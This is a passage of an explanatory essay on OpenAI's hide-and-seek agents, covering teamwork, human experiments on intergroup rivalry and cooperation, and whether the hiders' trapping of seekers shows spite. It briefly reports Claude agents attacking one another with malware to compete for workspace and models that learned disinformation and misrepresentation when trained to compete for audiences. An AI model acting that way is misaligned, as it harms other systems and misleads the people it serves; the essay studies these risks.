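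Agents with separate policies also reached all six stages, but more slowly than agents that shared one. Separate policies can make it easier to divide the work, because one hider can specialise in ramps and another in doorways. But each agent then has to learn to work with teammates whose policies are changing in different ways.

The rule that teammates can undo one another's locks seems to have mattered more. Baker and colleagues found that agents needed far more experience when only the agent that locked an object could unlock it. Under that rule, a box locked in the wrong place would be useless to everyone else until the hider that locked it came back. This must happen constantly early in training, when agents lock things almost at random. With team locks, the nearest hider can unlock the box.

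Team locks also allow one hider's mistake to endanger the others. As programmed, a locked box stays locked while no team member is near it, but every team member within reach has to keep choosing the lock action or the box unlocks. Three hiders standing still beside the walls of a finished shelter must therefore all keep choosing to lock. This is easier to learn than building the shelter.

The value function probably helped with teamwork as well, because it has access to the full game state. It can give closing the last gap a very different score depending on whether a teammate is still outside, even if the hider at the gap cannot see that teammate. Over time, the policy can learn to wait or look around before closing the gap.

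When OpenAI restricted the value function, the agents did not get beyond ramp use. The restriction removed information about objects and opponents as well as teammates, so the failure may have had little to do with teamwork. Hiding only the information about teammates would test more precisely how much that information helped.

### Working with familiar partners

The hiders learned to coordinate with agents that ran the same network and had trained alongside them, which is much easier than coordinating with unfamiliar agents. If one network learns to build in the nearest corner and another in the nearest doorway, each may do well with copies of itself but badly in a mixed team.

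Researchers usually test whether agents can work with unfamiliar teammates through cross-play, which pairs agents that trained independently. OpenAI could have paired hiders from different runs, since it had three main training runs, but no published hide-and-seek study appears to include such a test. The version with separate policies doesn't test this either, because its agents trained together from the beginning. The games with four to six hiders only added more copies of the same policy.

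Cross-play has revealed large problems in other games. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs that played both roles in simple cooperative games. Performance was clearly worse when the two roles came from independently written programs than when both came from the same one.

The same study suggests that being a copy is not enough to coordinate well. In one game, the first player sees either a cat or a dog and must help the second player guess which it is. The first player can switch on a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that the second player can see the animal. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Two strangers have no agreement about what the light means, so they do best to remove the wall and earn a guaranteed 5 points.

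OpenAI's GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75 per cent of cases, but in only about 5 per cent when the researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy. It could have gained from this if both copies had settled on one meaning for the light, but it always switched the light on, whichever animal it saw, so the signal carried no information. Newer models did not reliably do better, and GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

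Hiders learn to coordinate through shared trial and error, so they do not have to guess which convention a copy would choose. If two hiders keep going to the same box, they waste time and lose reward, and training gradually changes what both of them do. It is unclear how well they would coordinate with a partner that had a different training history.

### Pairs and larger teams of language models

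Copies of a model can sometimes coordinate without such a history, especially in pairs. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 language models that the other players were running the same model, then had them play single-round games without communication. They scored the results on a scale where 0 is a baseline Nash equilibrium, +1 is the best joint result and −1 is the worst.

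In two-player games, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged between 0.77 and 1.00, depending on how many actions were available. Most smaller models also beat the baseline on average, and they did best when both players had to choose the same action. When the players had to choose different actions, several models scored below −0.5. They failed to coordinate in the same way as two hiders who go to the same box.

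Results were worse in games with two teams of two or three agents. When agents had three possible actions, 9 of the 11 models scored below the baseline in nearly every kind of game, mostly between −0.07 and −0.26. The other two clearly beat the baseline only in games where each team needed a certain number of members to take an action. Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that an agent in a larger team has many more combinations of teammates' choices to consider.

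These results are only loosely comparable with hide-and-seek. Because of the cost, the researchers did not test the two strongest models in the team games, so the decline applies only to models with at most 14 billion parameters. They also scored the combined result of both teams. In hide-and-seek, one team's gain is the other's loss, so coordination cannot improve the combined score. The study is better evidence about how several copies act together than about how a team beats an opponent.

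Agents that can communicate may still coordinate poorly if they don't know what a joint task requires. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) tests teams in a game of exploration and crafting, where agents can broadcast messages and keep notes. On the hard setting, Google's Gemma-4-31B scored 0.7 per cent for coordination when it had only the rules of the basic game. Adding the rules for working together, and cues during play about particular targets, raised this to 8.8 per cent.

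### Training one teammate at a time

Training can change part of a team at a time. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of training Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on games such as Werewolves. In these games, a majority tries to identify a hidden minority by talking and voting. Before reinforcement learning, the model learned to imitate winning players, after which it won 56.7 per cent of the time on the three training games and 39.7 per cent on three new ones.

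| What the model controlled in training | Win rate on training games | Win rate on new games |
|---|---|---|
| One player, with teammates that did not change | 81.1% | 54.4% |
| A whole team | 80.3% | About 47% |
| Both teams | 68.6% | 42.8% |

The figures for controlling both teams, the setup closest to hide-and-seek, come from early in training. That run broke down near its 90th update, when the model started producing text until it reached the length limit, and restarting the run did not help. All 12 runs that trained a single player finished without this problem.

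Single-player training also taught the model to work with teammates. After reinforcement learning, all the villagers in Werewolves voted for the same werewolf on the first day in 37 of 60 games, up from 15 before, and they won 36 of those 37. One possible reason for the better results on new games is that a player whose teammates stay fixed cannot rely on habits the whole team develops together.

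The advantage on new games is less certain than it looks in the table. A second run of the single-player method reached 51.4 per cent on the new games but then fell to 38.1 per cent, and ten shorter runs averaged 45.8 per cent. The gap between 54.4 and 47 per cent is therefore no larger than the differences between runs of the same method. In the tests, the trained model played every member of its team, so it never had to work with an unfamiliar partner.

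## Whether rivalry between teams causes cooperation within them

Hiders learned to work together while competing against seekers, but this doesn't by itself show that the competition caused the teamwork. The general idea is more than a century old. Weisel and Zultan (2021), in *Perceived Level of Threat and Cooperation*, quote the social scientist Sumner, who argued that war with outsiders makes peace inside a group.

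The idea contains two claims. The first, about coordination, is that rivalry makes teammates better at acting together when they already want the same result. The second, about cooperation, is that rivalry makes self-interested members willing to help their team when they could gain by not helping. Sumner's remark is about cooperation, but hide-and-seek can provide evidence only about coordination.

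### What the shared reward rules out

Hiders share one reward and receive no penalty for their actions within the play area. A hider therefore gains nothing by free riding, which means benefiting from the others' work without contributing.

A change to the rules would give each hider a reason to leave work to its teammates. For example, carrying a box could take 20 points from the carrier and give 12 points to each of three hiders, including the carrier. The team would gain 36 − 20 = 16 points, but the carrier would lose 8, so each hider would do best to let a teammate carry the box. If hiders carried more boxes under these rules when they had rivals than when they did not, that would support the claim that rivalry between teams causes cooperation within them.

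*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* says that with team rewards, agents "are required to collaborate in order to succeed". This is too strong even if "collaborate" only means coordinate, since a lone hider and a lone seeker also went through all six stages.

### The missing comparison

The hiders coordinated, for example by bringing separate boxes to one site. The experiment does not show that rivalry caused this, because no version of it gave a team a similar task without rivals. Teams of two and three locked more boxes than a lone hider, but all of them faced seekers. The agents trained on curiosity had no opponents, but they also had a different reward.

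A fairer test would keep the shared reward and have some teams hide from seekers that learn and others from cameras that sweep the arena in a fixed pattern. The researchers could then count how often two hiders go for the same box.

Hiders might coordinate well even with the cameras, since two who go for the same box waste time whatever they are hiding from. Rivalry could still improve coordination by making the task harder. For example, a teammate became much more useful once seekers could surf and the hiders had to lock every box.

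### Why keeping one's money pays

The standard way to study the cooperation claim is a public goods game, in which people decide how much of their own money to put into a common pot. In the version used in *Between-group competition and human cooperation* (Puurtinen and Mappes, 2008), four people each start with 20 units. The experimenters double the pot and divide it equally among the four, including anyone who gave nothing.

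Each unit a player gives becomes two, and the player gets back a quarter of that, or 0.5. Giving a unit therefore leaves the player 0.5 worse off, whatever the others do. The table shows what one player ends up with.

| | The other three give everything | The other three give nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Player gives 20 | 40 | 10 |
| Player keeps 20 | 50 | 20 |

Keeping the money is worth 10 units more in both columns. But if all four players reason this way, they end up with 20 each instead of 40.

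Puurtinen and Mappes then added a rival group. After each round, they compared the total earnings of two groups and took twice the difference from the poorer group to give to the richer one. Members shared the gain or loss equally. A unit given to the pot raises the group's total by 1, so it improves the group's result in the contest by 2, or 0.5 per member. The giver's sum is now

−1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 0

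Giving no longer lowers the giver's own payoff. If the transfer were three times the difference, each unit given would earn the giver a net 0.25, so even a completely selfish player should give everything.

### When competition makes helping cheaper

Puurtinen and Mappes had 192 students play ten rounds with group competition and ten without. Half the sessions started with the competitive rounds, and half with the others. The students were anonymous, could not communicate and changed groups every round, so they could not build a reputation or repay one another.

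The students earned an average of 333 units over ten rounds with competition and 251 without. Each would have earned 200 units if nobody gave anything and 400 if everyone gave everything, so these earnings imply that the students gave about 67 per cent of their money with competition and 26 per cent without. Giving declined over the ten rounds when there was no competition and stayed nearly constant when there was.

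This is a large effect, but competition changed the payoffs so that helping the group was free, so it does not show that rivalry made people more willing to make sacrifices. Under competition, the students also reported more anger at people who gave less than they did (by 14 points on a scale of 0 to 100) and more guilt when they earned more than the others (by 5 points). They reported these feelings only after playing both versions, so their answers may partly reflect how they compared the two.

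### When the cost of helping stays the same

An experiment by Bornstein and Ben-Yossef (1994), which Weisel and Zultan describe in their review, has the kind of control that hide-and-seek lacks. In one version, three people chose whether to contribute to their group, at a cost to themselves. In the other, contributing had the same effects within the group but also took money from a rival group. People contributed 54.7 per cent of the time when there was a rival group and 27.2 per cent when there wasn't.

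In this game, competition did not reduce what people gave up by helping, yet they helped twice as often. This is much better evidence that rivalry between teams causes cooperation within them than a game in which competition lets people help without giving anything up.

The effect of rivalry depends on how people understand the threat. Weisel and Zultan kept the payoffs the same but changed the instructions. When the instructions compared the two groups' total contributions, rivalry had only a small effect overall, though it raised contributions from 33 to 55 per cent among people with a generous disposition. When the instructions described how each rival's contribution would reduce the player's own earnings, rivalry lowered contributions from 61 to 31 per cent. Weisel and Zultan conclude that people help whichever they see as under threat, the group or themselves.

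People may also give more when they merely see how another group is doing. In *The Inter-Group Comparison*, Böhm and Rockenbach (2013) had 216 students play 20 rounds of a public goods game in fixed groups. After each round, all learned their own group's average contribution, and some also learned the average of a second group, whose choices didn't affect their earnings.

| | Own group's average only | Both groups' averages |
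|---|---|---|
| Groups of three, each token given costs 0.3 | 3.98 of 12 tokens | 5.52 of 12 tokens |
| Groups of four, each token given costs 0.6 | 2.73 of 12 tokens | 4.07 of 12 tokens |

Contributions were about 40 per cent higher when students could see the other group's average. The researchers attribute this to a wish to be ahead of the other group. Students whose group was behind tended to give more in the next round, but those whose group was ahead tended to give somewhat less. A wish to be ahead explains the decrease less well than the increase. Some students may have treated the other group's average as a guide to what was normal, and so copied the other group as much as they competed with it.

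### A target works as well as a rival

A contest between groups also gives each group a goal. To separate the effect of rivalry from the effect of having a goal, Jordan, Jordan and Rand (2017), in *No unique effect of intergroup competition on cooperation*, ran four online studies with 2,828 people. Each person was in a group of ten, had 30 units, and decided once how many to give to a shared pot. The experimenters doubled the pot and divided it equally among the group, so the giver lost 0.8 of each unit given.

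In the competition, each member of the group that gave more won 10 extra units, and the other group won nothing extra. In a second version, a group won the prize if it gave more than another group had given earlier, without affecting the earlier group. In a third, a group only had to give more than a randomly chosen number. The fourth study replaced the money with the title of "gold-star contributor".

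| Share of money given | No prize | Competition | Beat an earlier group | Beat a random number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 52% | 65% | 70% | – |
| Study 2 | 54% | 72% | 75% | 71% |
| Study 3 | 59% | 74% | 69% | 72% |
| Study 4 (title only) | 58% | 71% | 72% | 72% |

Competition raised giving in every study, but targets that involved no competition raised it by about as much. With all four studies combined, the researchers had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 4.84 percentage points between competition and the other targets, and they found none. An extra effect of rivalry much larger than that is therefore unlikely in this game. Unlike the other targets, competition also lowered people's regard for members of other groups.

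Jordan and colleagues point out that a target gives even selfish people some reason to contribute, because their contribution might win the prize. That incentive is too weak to explain what people did. Giving 5 more units cost 4. If contributions varied as widely as they did in Study 1's competition, those 5 units would have changed the winner only about 3 or 4 times in 100, earning the giver less than half a unit of prize money on average. Even someone certain that their contribution would decide the winner should not have given more than 10 units for a prize of 10. People in that competition gave about 19 on average, and about 16 with no prize. Study 4 offered no prize money.

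People therefore seem to give more, at a real cost to themselves, when their group has a goal, such as beating a rival. This is consistent with Bornstein and Ben-Yossef's results, because their group without a rival had no comparable goal. Having one might have raised that group's contributions as well.

### Cooperation after a conflict

In the experiments described so far, the rival was present when people decided whether to help. Beekman, Cheung and Levely (2014), in *The Effect of Conflict History on Cooperation Within and Between Groups*, studied cooperation after a conflict. Their 300 participants were in groups of three, and most first played ten rounds of a contest in which two groups spent money to compete for a prize. A group's chance of winning was its share of the total spending.

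They then received 100 units per round and could keep them, put them in an account that benefited only their own group, or put them in a joint account that also benefited another group. The other group was either their former rival or one they had never met. The experimenters multiplied money in the own-group account by 1.5. They doubled money in the joint account in some sessions and tripled it in others, so contributing to the joint account always produced the highest combined payoff.

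| Joint account | Previous contest | Given to own group | Given to both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | None | 7.7 | 33.2 |
| Doubled | Against a different group | 10.1 | 41.6 |
| Doubled | Against the same group | 15.0 | 38.6 |
| Tripled | Against a different group | 5.4 | 58.5 |
| Tripled | Against the same group | 7.5 | 44.5 |

The researchers conclude that conflict raises cooperation within groups and lowers it between them. In one part of the experiment, people paired with a former rival gave 15.0 units to their own group, compared with 7.7 for people who had not played the contest. In another part, where the joint account tripled the money, people gave 44.5 units to it if the other group was a former rival and 58.5 if it was not. The second difference is only marginally significant when each pair of groups counts as one observation (p = 0.059).

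When the joint account only doubled the money, having a former rival as the other group did not significantly change how much people gave to it. People who had fought a different group gave 10.1 units to their own group, which was not significantly different from 7.7. Fighting alongside teammates was therefore not clearly enough to make people more generous towards them, and the former rival may also have had to be present.

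### Attackers and defenders

Hiders and seekers have different jobs, and people in similar defending and attacking roles do not cooperate equally well. In *In-Group Defense, Out-Group Aggression, and Coordination Failures in Intergroup Conflict* (2016), De Dreu, Gross and colleagues divided 276 people into 46 matches of three attackers against three defenders. Each person had 20 units per round and chose how much to spend on the fight. If the attackers spent more in total than the defenders, they took everything the defenders had left. Otherwise, everyone kept what they had not spent.

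In the basic version, defenders spent about 10.6 units each and attackers about 7.7. Attackers won 22.5 per cent of the rounds, fewer than the 32 per cent that game theory predicts for selfish players. A later study, *Environmental stress increases out-group aggression and intergroup conflict in humans*, also found that people contributed less to attack than to defence.

De Dreu and colleagues tried two remedies, and the results help separate cooperation from coordination. In one experiment, people could pay to punish members of their own group. The share of attackers who contributed nothing fell from 23 to 13 per cent, but attackers did not win more often. In the other experiment, group members decided one after another and could see what the earlier ones had spent. This had no clear effect on how much attackers spent on average, but they learned when to join in and when to save their money,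 and they won 35 per cent of rounds instead of 20 per cent.

The roles resemble those in hide-and-seek because defenders succeed by keeping attackers out, while attackers have to find a way in. But seekers give up nothing by making an effort, so any difficulty they have working together would have to come from poor coordination, not from the reluctance that punishment reduced. Every group in these experiments had a rival, so the results show how the role and the order of decisions affect teamwork, but not whether rivalry produces it.

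### Passing in simulated soccer

Shortly before the hide-and-seek experiment, Liu, Lever and colleagues at DeepMind also saw teamwork develop within competing teams. In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019), they trained agents to play two-a-side soccer in the MuJoCo simulator. They drew the four players in each match at random from a population of 32, so agents had to play with many different partners.

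The agents first moved at random and then both chased the ball. Later they spread out and passed. The researchers tested passing by giving one player the ball with two opponents in front of it and a teammate to the left or right. Over 100 episodes of each version, agents early in training completed 0 and 31 passes, while agents later in training completed 76 and 56. Passes of more than 10 metres also became much more common in ordinary matches.

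Soccer comes closer than hide-and-seek to a conflict between individual and team. Besides rewards for goals, each agent received a small reward for moving towards the ball, which encouraged both teammates to chase it. When an agent's results fell too far behind another's, it could be replaced by a slightly altered copy of the stronger agent, including its weights for each reward. The weight on moving towards the ball soon fell. Competition thus brought the agents' individual rewards closer to the team's interest.

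However, this is a kind of selection between agents, and the researchers based it on match results that both teammates shared. Training gradually removed the individual reward that had made selfish play attractive, so the agents did not learn to make sacrifices while that reward stayed fixed. OpenAI's researchers also used team rewards, but they needed neither a population of agents nor individual rewards that changed during training.

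Liu and colleagues had no condition without opponents either. Opponents probably made passing more useful, since a player with nobody in the way can just take the ball to the goal. A fixed obstacle might have had some of the same effect.

### A tournament between language models

*Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, August 2025) is a more direct machine test of the cooperation claim. It tests a theory that repeated contact and rivalry between groups produce more cooperation together than either does alone. Six copies of a language model played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Two players who cooperated got 3 points each, and two who defected got 1 each. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the other got 0. The prompts called the choices "action_a" and "action_b" to avoid suggesting which was nicer.

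The researchers ran each of three conditions five times per model. The first had no teams, and everyone played everyone. The second had two teams of three, and players met only members of the other team. The third had two teams, and everyone played everyone, including teammates.

| Share of cooperative choices | No teams | Teams, rivals only | Teams, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14b, all rounds | 22% | 23% | 32% |
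| Phi4 reasoning, all rounds | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14b, all rounds | 50% | 59% | 55% |
| Qwen3 14b, first round with a new player | 27% | 26% | 39% |
| Phi4 reasoning, first round with a new player | 29% | 29% | 43% |
| Cogito 14b, first round with a new player | 61% | 71% | 65% |

Qwen3 and Phi4 cooperated most when they played both teammates and rivals, mainly because they cooperated more with their teammates. Cogito instead cooperated most when it met only rivals, and it treated teammates and rivals much the same. Cogito also did worst on questions about the game, so Tonini and Galke suggest that it did not understand the situation well enough to play strategically.

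The results for Qwen3 and Phi4 fit the theory, but the goal given in the prompt also changed between conditions. Without teams, each player's goal was the highest personal score. When players had teams but played only rivals, the goal was the highest group score, and in the last condition it was both. Two teammates earn 6 points together if both cooperate, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does. A model that follows an instruction to raise its group's score should therefore cooperate with teammates even if no other team exists.

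The condition with only rivals cannot show whether rivalry alone produces cooperation within a team, because teammates never met in it. To isolate the effect of rivalry, the researchers would need a condition in which teammates play together for a group score without an opposing team.

The first-round results have a similar problem. The models did not know whether a new player was a teammate, but 6 of the 15 matches in the last condition were between teammates, compared with none in the condition with only rivals. Cooperating with a stranger was therefore more likely to benefit the team in the last condition. For Qwen3 and Phi4, the confidence intervals for first-round cooperation in the last condition also overlap slightly with those for play without teams.

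### Which claim each study supports

The studies differ in whether anyone could gain by not helping, and in what changed when the researchers added a rival.

| Study | Could a member gain by not helping? | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-seek | No | Teams coordinate under rivalry; no test of whether rivalry is the cause |
| Liu and colleagues | At first, through the reward for chasing the ball | The same |
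| De Dreu and colleagues | Yes | Coordination depends on a team's role and how it makes decisions |
| Puurtinen and Mappes | Only without competition | Cooperation, because rivalry made helping free |
| Bornstein and Ben-Yossef | Yes | Cooperation, even when helping costs as much as before |
| Böhm and Rockenbach | Yes | Cooperation, from seeing another group's results |
| Jordan and colleagues | Yes | Cooperation, but a target without a rival works as well |
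| Beekman and colleagues | Yes | Cooperation, when the former rival is still present |
| Tonini and Galke | Yes, in personal score | Cooperation between teammates, but the instructions may explain it |

The cooperation claim is therefore well supported in people, though a rival is only one of several things that make them help their group. The claim remains largely untested in artificial agents. The coordination claim is plausible for both, but none of these studies compared how well a team coordinates with and without a rival.

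## Tactics aimed at the opponents, and whether they show hostility

In the main game, hiders mostly protected themselves by running away, building shelters and locking up tools. In a variant called the food protection game, they pushed the seekers into a corner and walled them in. The hiders earned more reward by doing this, even though it looks hostile. A game with opposed rewards cannot show whether an agent harms its opponents for gain or for its own sake. To find out, researchers would need a game in which harming a rival doesn't increase the agent's reward.

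### How directly each tactic affects the opponents

The hiders' tactics can be put in order by how much they restrict the seekers.

| Type of tactic | Examples | What the seekers can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Running, hiding behind a wall, carrying a box as a shield, staying in a shelter | Move around and use any loose object |
| Denial of tools | Locking ramps and boxes, pushing ramps out of the arena | Move around, but with fewer tools |
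| Confinement | Pushing seekers into a corner and closing it off with boxes | Move only within the corner |

Shelters are close to the boundary between evasion and confinement. Like a trap, a shelter separates the two teams with boxes and walls, but the hiders enclose themselves, restricting their own movement and leaving the seekers the rest of the arena.

The seekers' known tactics in the main game all aim to get a hider into view. A seeker doesn't need to push or trap a hider, because the hiders receive the full penalty as soon as one of them is visible.

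Agents do not necessarily progress through the tactics in the table's order as they improve. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* describes no traps in the main game, even though the seekers cannot move during its preparation phase either. A likely reason is that one shelter keeps out every seeker, whereas to trap the seekers, the hiders would first have to find them all.

### The food protection game

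In this variant, three hiders and two seekers play in a walled, otherwise empty arena with seven elongated boxes. Fifty food pellets are scattered over a central square two thirds the size of the arena. When a seeker collects a pellet, the pellet disappears for good, every seeker gets +3 and every hider gets −3. Nobody earns anything for seeing or hiding.

If the seekers collect 20 pellets, each seeker finishes with +60 and each hider with −60. Leaving aside a small penalty described below, a hider's score can range from −150 to zero, so hiders can only reduce their losses by limiting how many pellets the seekers collect.

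An episode lasts 200 steps.

| Steps | Who can move |
|---|---|
| 1–100 (preparation phase) | Hiders only |
| 101–140 | Both teams |
| 141–200 (food collecting period) | Seekers only |

After the preparation phase, a hider also loses 1 point for being too close to the arena's walls. The researchers added this penalty to keep the hiders near the food.

The researchers had designed the game to encourage larger shelters and expected the hiders to enclose as much of the food as possible, but the hiders never did. After about 70 billion samples of training, they instead learned to search the arena for the seekers during the preparation phase and push them into a corner. Two hiders did the pushing while the third followed at a distance. Once the seekers were in the corner, the third hider quickly fetched a box to close it off, without blocking the other two hiders' way out. The hiders also learned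 to use two boxes, which made it harder for the seekers to escape.

The researchers call this behaviour "completely surprising". It is a better example of teamwork than carrying separate boxes to a building site, because the third hider has to wait for the right moment. If it closed the corner too early, it would shut the seekers out or trap its teammates inside. The paper illustrates the tactic with a single episode and does not report how often it succeeded.

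The researchers also changed when the penalty for being near a wall applied. The hiders still trapped the seekers, but in a slightly different way each time.

| When the penalty applied | How the hiders trapped the seekers | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Never | One hider stayed in the corner with the seekers | 35 billion |
| After the preparation phase | All the hiders left before the corner was closed | 70 billion |
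| Throughout the episode | Hiders stayed near the centre and pushed the seekers with an elongated box | 140 billion |

These differences follow from the rules. Without a penalty, a hider lost nothing by staying in the corner. In the standard version, hiders could go there freely for 100 steps but had to leave by the time the seekers could move. When the penalty applied throughout, they used a long box to push from a distance. Each extension of the penalty doubled the training needed, but the hiders still found a way to confine the seekers.

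### Why trapping the seekers paid

A shelter around the food would have had to be very large. If "two thirds" refers to the length of the square's sides, as the sizes do in OpenAI's other food games, the food covered 44 per cent of the floor and the square's perimeter was 2.7 times the length of one side of the arena. In the version with moving food, hiders with eight long boxes had given up on a square with less than half that perimeter. Two boxes were enough to close off a corner, because it already has two walls.

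The episode's timing also favoured trapping the seekers. They could not resist during the first 100 steps. Hiders could not move during the last 60, so any defence had to keep working without their help. A box across a corner still held the seekers in during those last steps, when a hider guarding the food would have been little use.

Trapping seekers was probably also easier to learn gradually than enclosing the food. If the hiders trap only one of the two seekers, the other has to collect all the food alone and may run out of time, but an enclosure with one gap may protect very little.

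The designers' choices therefore largely explain the tactic. They made the seekers helpless at the start, spread the food too widely to enclose, and rewarded the hiders only for food the seekers failed to collect.

### Harm for gain and harm for its own sake

Trapping the seekers is a hostile act, since it deprives them of movement and reward. It is less clear whether the hiders wanted to harm the seekers, which matters more for predicting what they would do in another game.

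Instrumental harm is harm an agent does as a means to something else, such as a higher reward. Spite is a desire to harm for its own sake. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) call an agent spiteful if it is intrinsically motivated, at least in some conditions, to frustrate what others want. Their definition covers a general wish to harm others, vengefulness, and a wish to harm members of a particular group. It excludes an agent that punishes cheats only to discourage cheating.

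An agent that harms its opponent only to reach its own goal has no reason to continue once the harm no longer helps it. A spiteful agent will give up something of its own to make the opponent worse off.

Harm done as a means to a goal can look fierce. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* (2026) describes an Anthropic test in which three groups of Claude agents were told to convert a system into different programming languages and attacked one another to compete for workspace. Their conflicting tasks could explain the attacks without any ill will.

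### Why the game cannot reveal spite

Suppose an agent cares about its own reward, *r*, and also about its opponent's reward, *s*. It tries to maximise

*r* − *bs*

where *b* measures spite. If *b* is 0, the agent cares only about itself. If *b* is 1, it wants its opponent to lose a point as much as it wants to gain one. In a zero-sum game, *s* = −*r*, so the total becomes

*r* + *br* = (1 + *b*)*r*

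When *b* is zero or more, this is the agent's own reward multiplied by a positive number. Scaling the reward this way does not change which policy scores highest, so the best policy is the same whether or not the agent is spiteful.

As an invented example, suppose the seekers collect 10 pellets if the hiders trap them and 30 if the hiders only guard the food. Trapping then gives each hider −30 and each seeker +30, while guarding gives each hider −90 and each seeker +90.

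| The hider's attitude to a seeker | Value of trapping | Value of guarding |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent (*b* = 0) | −30 | −90 |
| Spiteful (*b* = 1) | −60 | −180 |
| Mildly kind (*b* = −0.5) | −15 | −45 |

Trapping is better in every row, even the last, where the hider is kind enough to care half as much about a seeker's reward as about its own. The hider becomes indifferent between the two tactics only when *b* reaches −1, where it cares equally about both rewards.

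The number of opponents makes little difference. If a hider cares about each of the two seekers' rewards separately, its total is (1 + 2*b*)*r*, and the best policy is still the same for every *b* of zero or more. The researchers also normalised the advantages used in training, so multiplying every reward by a constant should hardly affect how the agents learn.

The derivation holds only when the two teams' rewards are exact opposites, so it does not cover the boundary penalties. In the main game, a spiteful seeker, unlike a self-interested one, has a reason to push a hider out of the play area just to make it lose 10 points.

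The episodes without outer walls could in principle have revealed seekers pushing hiders out. The published accounts contain no reports of this, or of anyone checking for it.

### The same policy on both teams

The same policy network controls both hiders and seekers, including the agents that build the trap and the agents caught in it. If an agent's role changed, it would start acting against the team it had been helping.

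This makes a lasting grudge against a particular group unlikely, because an agent's opponents change with its role. But the network could still have learned a general rule of harming whoever is on the other team, which would work equally well in either role.

In the version of the main game where hiders and seekers had separate policies, each agent always played the same role, so it could in principle have developed an attitude to a fixed set of opponents. The tactics were the same as when the two teams shared a policy, so they are not evidence of such an attitude.

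### Whether harming rivals could become a habit

A zero-sum reward favours self-interest and spite equally. A network might learn to keep its own reward high, or it might learn to make things worse for its opponents. The reward cannot determine which rule the network learns, because both score equally well in training. If it learns the second, it could keep harming its rivals in a later game where harming them brings no benefit.

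Macé and colleagues call this kind of rule a direct proxy for reward. They suggest that training on many zero-sum games could produce a general form of spite, and that training in groups that compete for scarce resources could produce spite towards outsiders. The food protection game combines both conditions. *Local competition promotes hurtful behaviour towards unknown others*, by Cason, Riedl and colleagues, provides some related evidence in people.

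Their other proposed causes fit hide-and-seek less well. An agent might learn spite by imitating vengeful people, but these agents had no human examples. Spite might also benefit an agent by frightening others into concessions, but hiders and seekers have nothing to bargain over. An agent might also become spiteful by generalising badly from its training.

There are reasons to doubt that hiders developed anything like spite. They observe where the seekers are and how they move, but not what reward the seekers receive. To want to frustrate the seekers, a hider would need some internal estimate of what they want. It could earn the same reward by following a simpler rule, such as keeping boxes between the seekers and the rest of the arena. Macé and colleagues expect preferences about others to be more likely when an agent can easily observe what the others want.

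The agents' hide-and-seek skills carried over only weakly to new tasks, so a habit of trapping seekers might not carry over well either.

Language models provide better evidence that a learned disposition can spread to new situations. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) studied reward models, which score the answers of other models during training. The models were trained on 1,000 pairs of answers in which the harmful answer was marked as better. In one of them, the preference for harmful answers rose from 0 per cent to between 86.0 and 97.3 per cent in seven areas outside the training data. However, the model learned this preference directly from harmful examples, not from competition.

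Cooperative behaviour can also carry over to new settings. In *You Only Align Once* (2026), researchers trained language models to cooperate, then moved them to Sugarscape, a simulation where agents trade and compete for resources. They gave 100 trained and 100 untrained agents the same prompt to exploit others. The trained agents succeeded in 91.5 per cent of trades, compared with 21.6 per cent for the untrained ones. If a cooperative disposition can persist in a new game despite a prompt to exploit others, a hostile one might persist too.

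*Moloch's Bargain* (2025) comes closer to the worry because it trained models to compete for audiences. Harmful behaviour such as misrepresentation and disinformation increased in nine of ten cases, and the exception was a Llama model that produced less disinformation on a social media task. This behaviour put the audience at risk rather than the rival models, and in most cases it rose along with the models' success. The results are good evidence that competition can teach models harmful tactics, but they do not show that models keep using those tactics once they no longer bring an advantage.

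Whether such tactics show hostility has become a more practical question since 2019 because researchers now train language models through zero-sum self-play. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite hide-and-seek in *GameSmith* as an example of how opponents that improve together create a curriculum. They used a language model to write new two-player games, and ended up with 29 families of games and 336 variants. A small model first learned from a larger model's games and then played against itself. Its average score on 13 reasoning benchmarks rose from 45.5 to 62.5 after the first stage and to 64.9 after the second. The benchmarks cover mathematics, knowledge, logic and tracking objects and situations, but they don't measure willingness to harm a rival.

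Macé and colleagues propose replacing zero-sum games, where possible, with tasks that teach the same abilities. Results in *GameSmith* suggest that this might not reduce performance much. In the first stage, training on the same amount of reasoning data without games produced a score of 60.8, 1.7 points lower than training with games. The comparison does not cover the second stage, in which the model learned from its own play.

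### What a test would need

A test for spite has to separate an agent's reward from its rival's loss. The simplest way is to let the agent give up points to take points from its rival, with nothing in return. Suppose the agent values each point its rival loses at *b* of its own points. Giving up *c* points to remove *d* of the rival's is then worth −*c* + *bd* to the agent, so it will do this only if *b* is greater than *c*/*d*. If giving up 1 point removes 5, for example, *b* must be above 0.2. Researchers could estimate how spiteful the agent is by varying *c*/*d*.

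Economists call this a money-burning game. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) describes a version in which people received 40 tokens, worth £0.40, and could spend them on reducing other people's bonuses. They gained no money by doing so. The experiment tested whether people would punish those who had earned their bonus by looking up a language model's answer. A test of whether competition causes spite would need a rival that had done nothing to deserve punishment.

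Another way is to let both sides gain. Suppose an agent can choose between 3 points for each player and 2 points for itself with none for its rival. A self-interested agent takes the 3 points. A spiteful agent prefers the second option if 2 is greater than 3 − 3*b*, or equivalently if *b* is above one third. The ordinary prisoner's dilemma is less useful here, because in a single round a self-interested player also does best by defecting.

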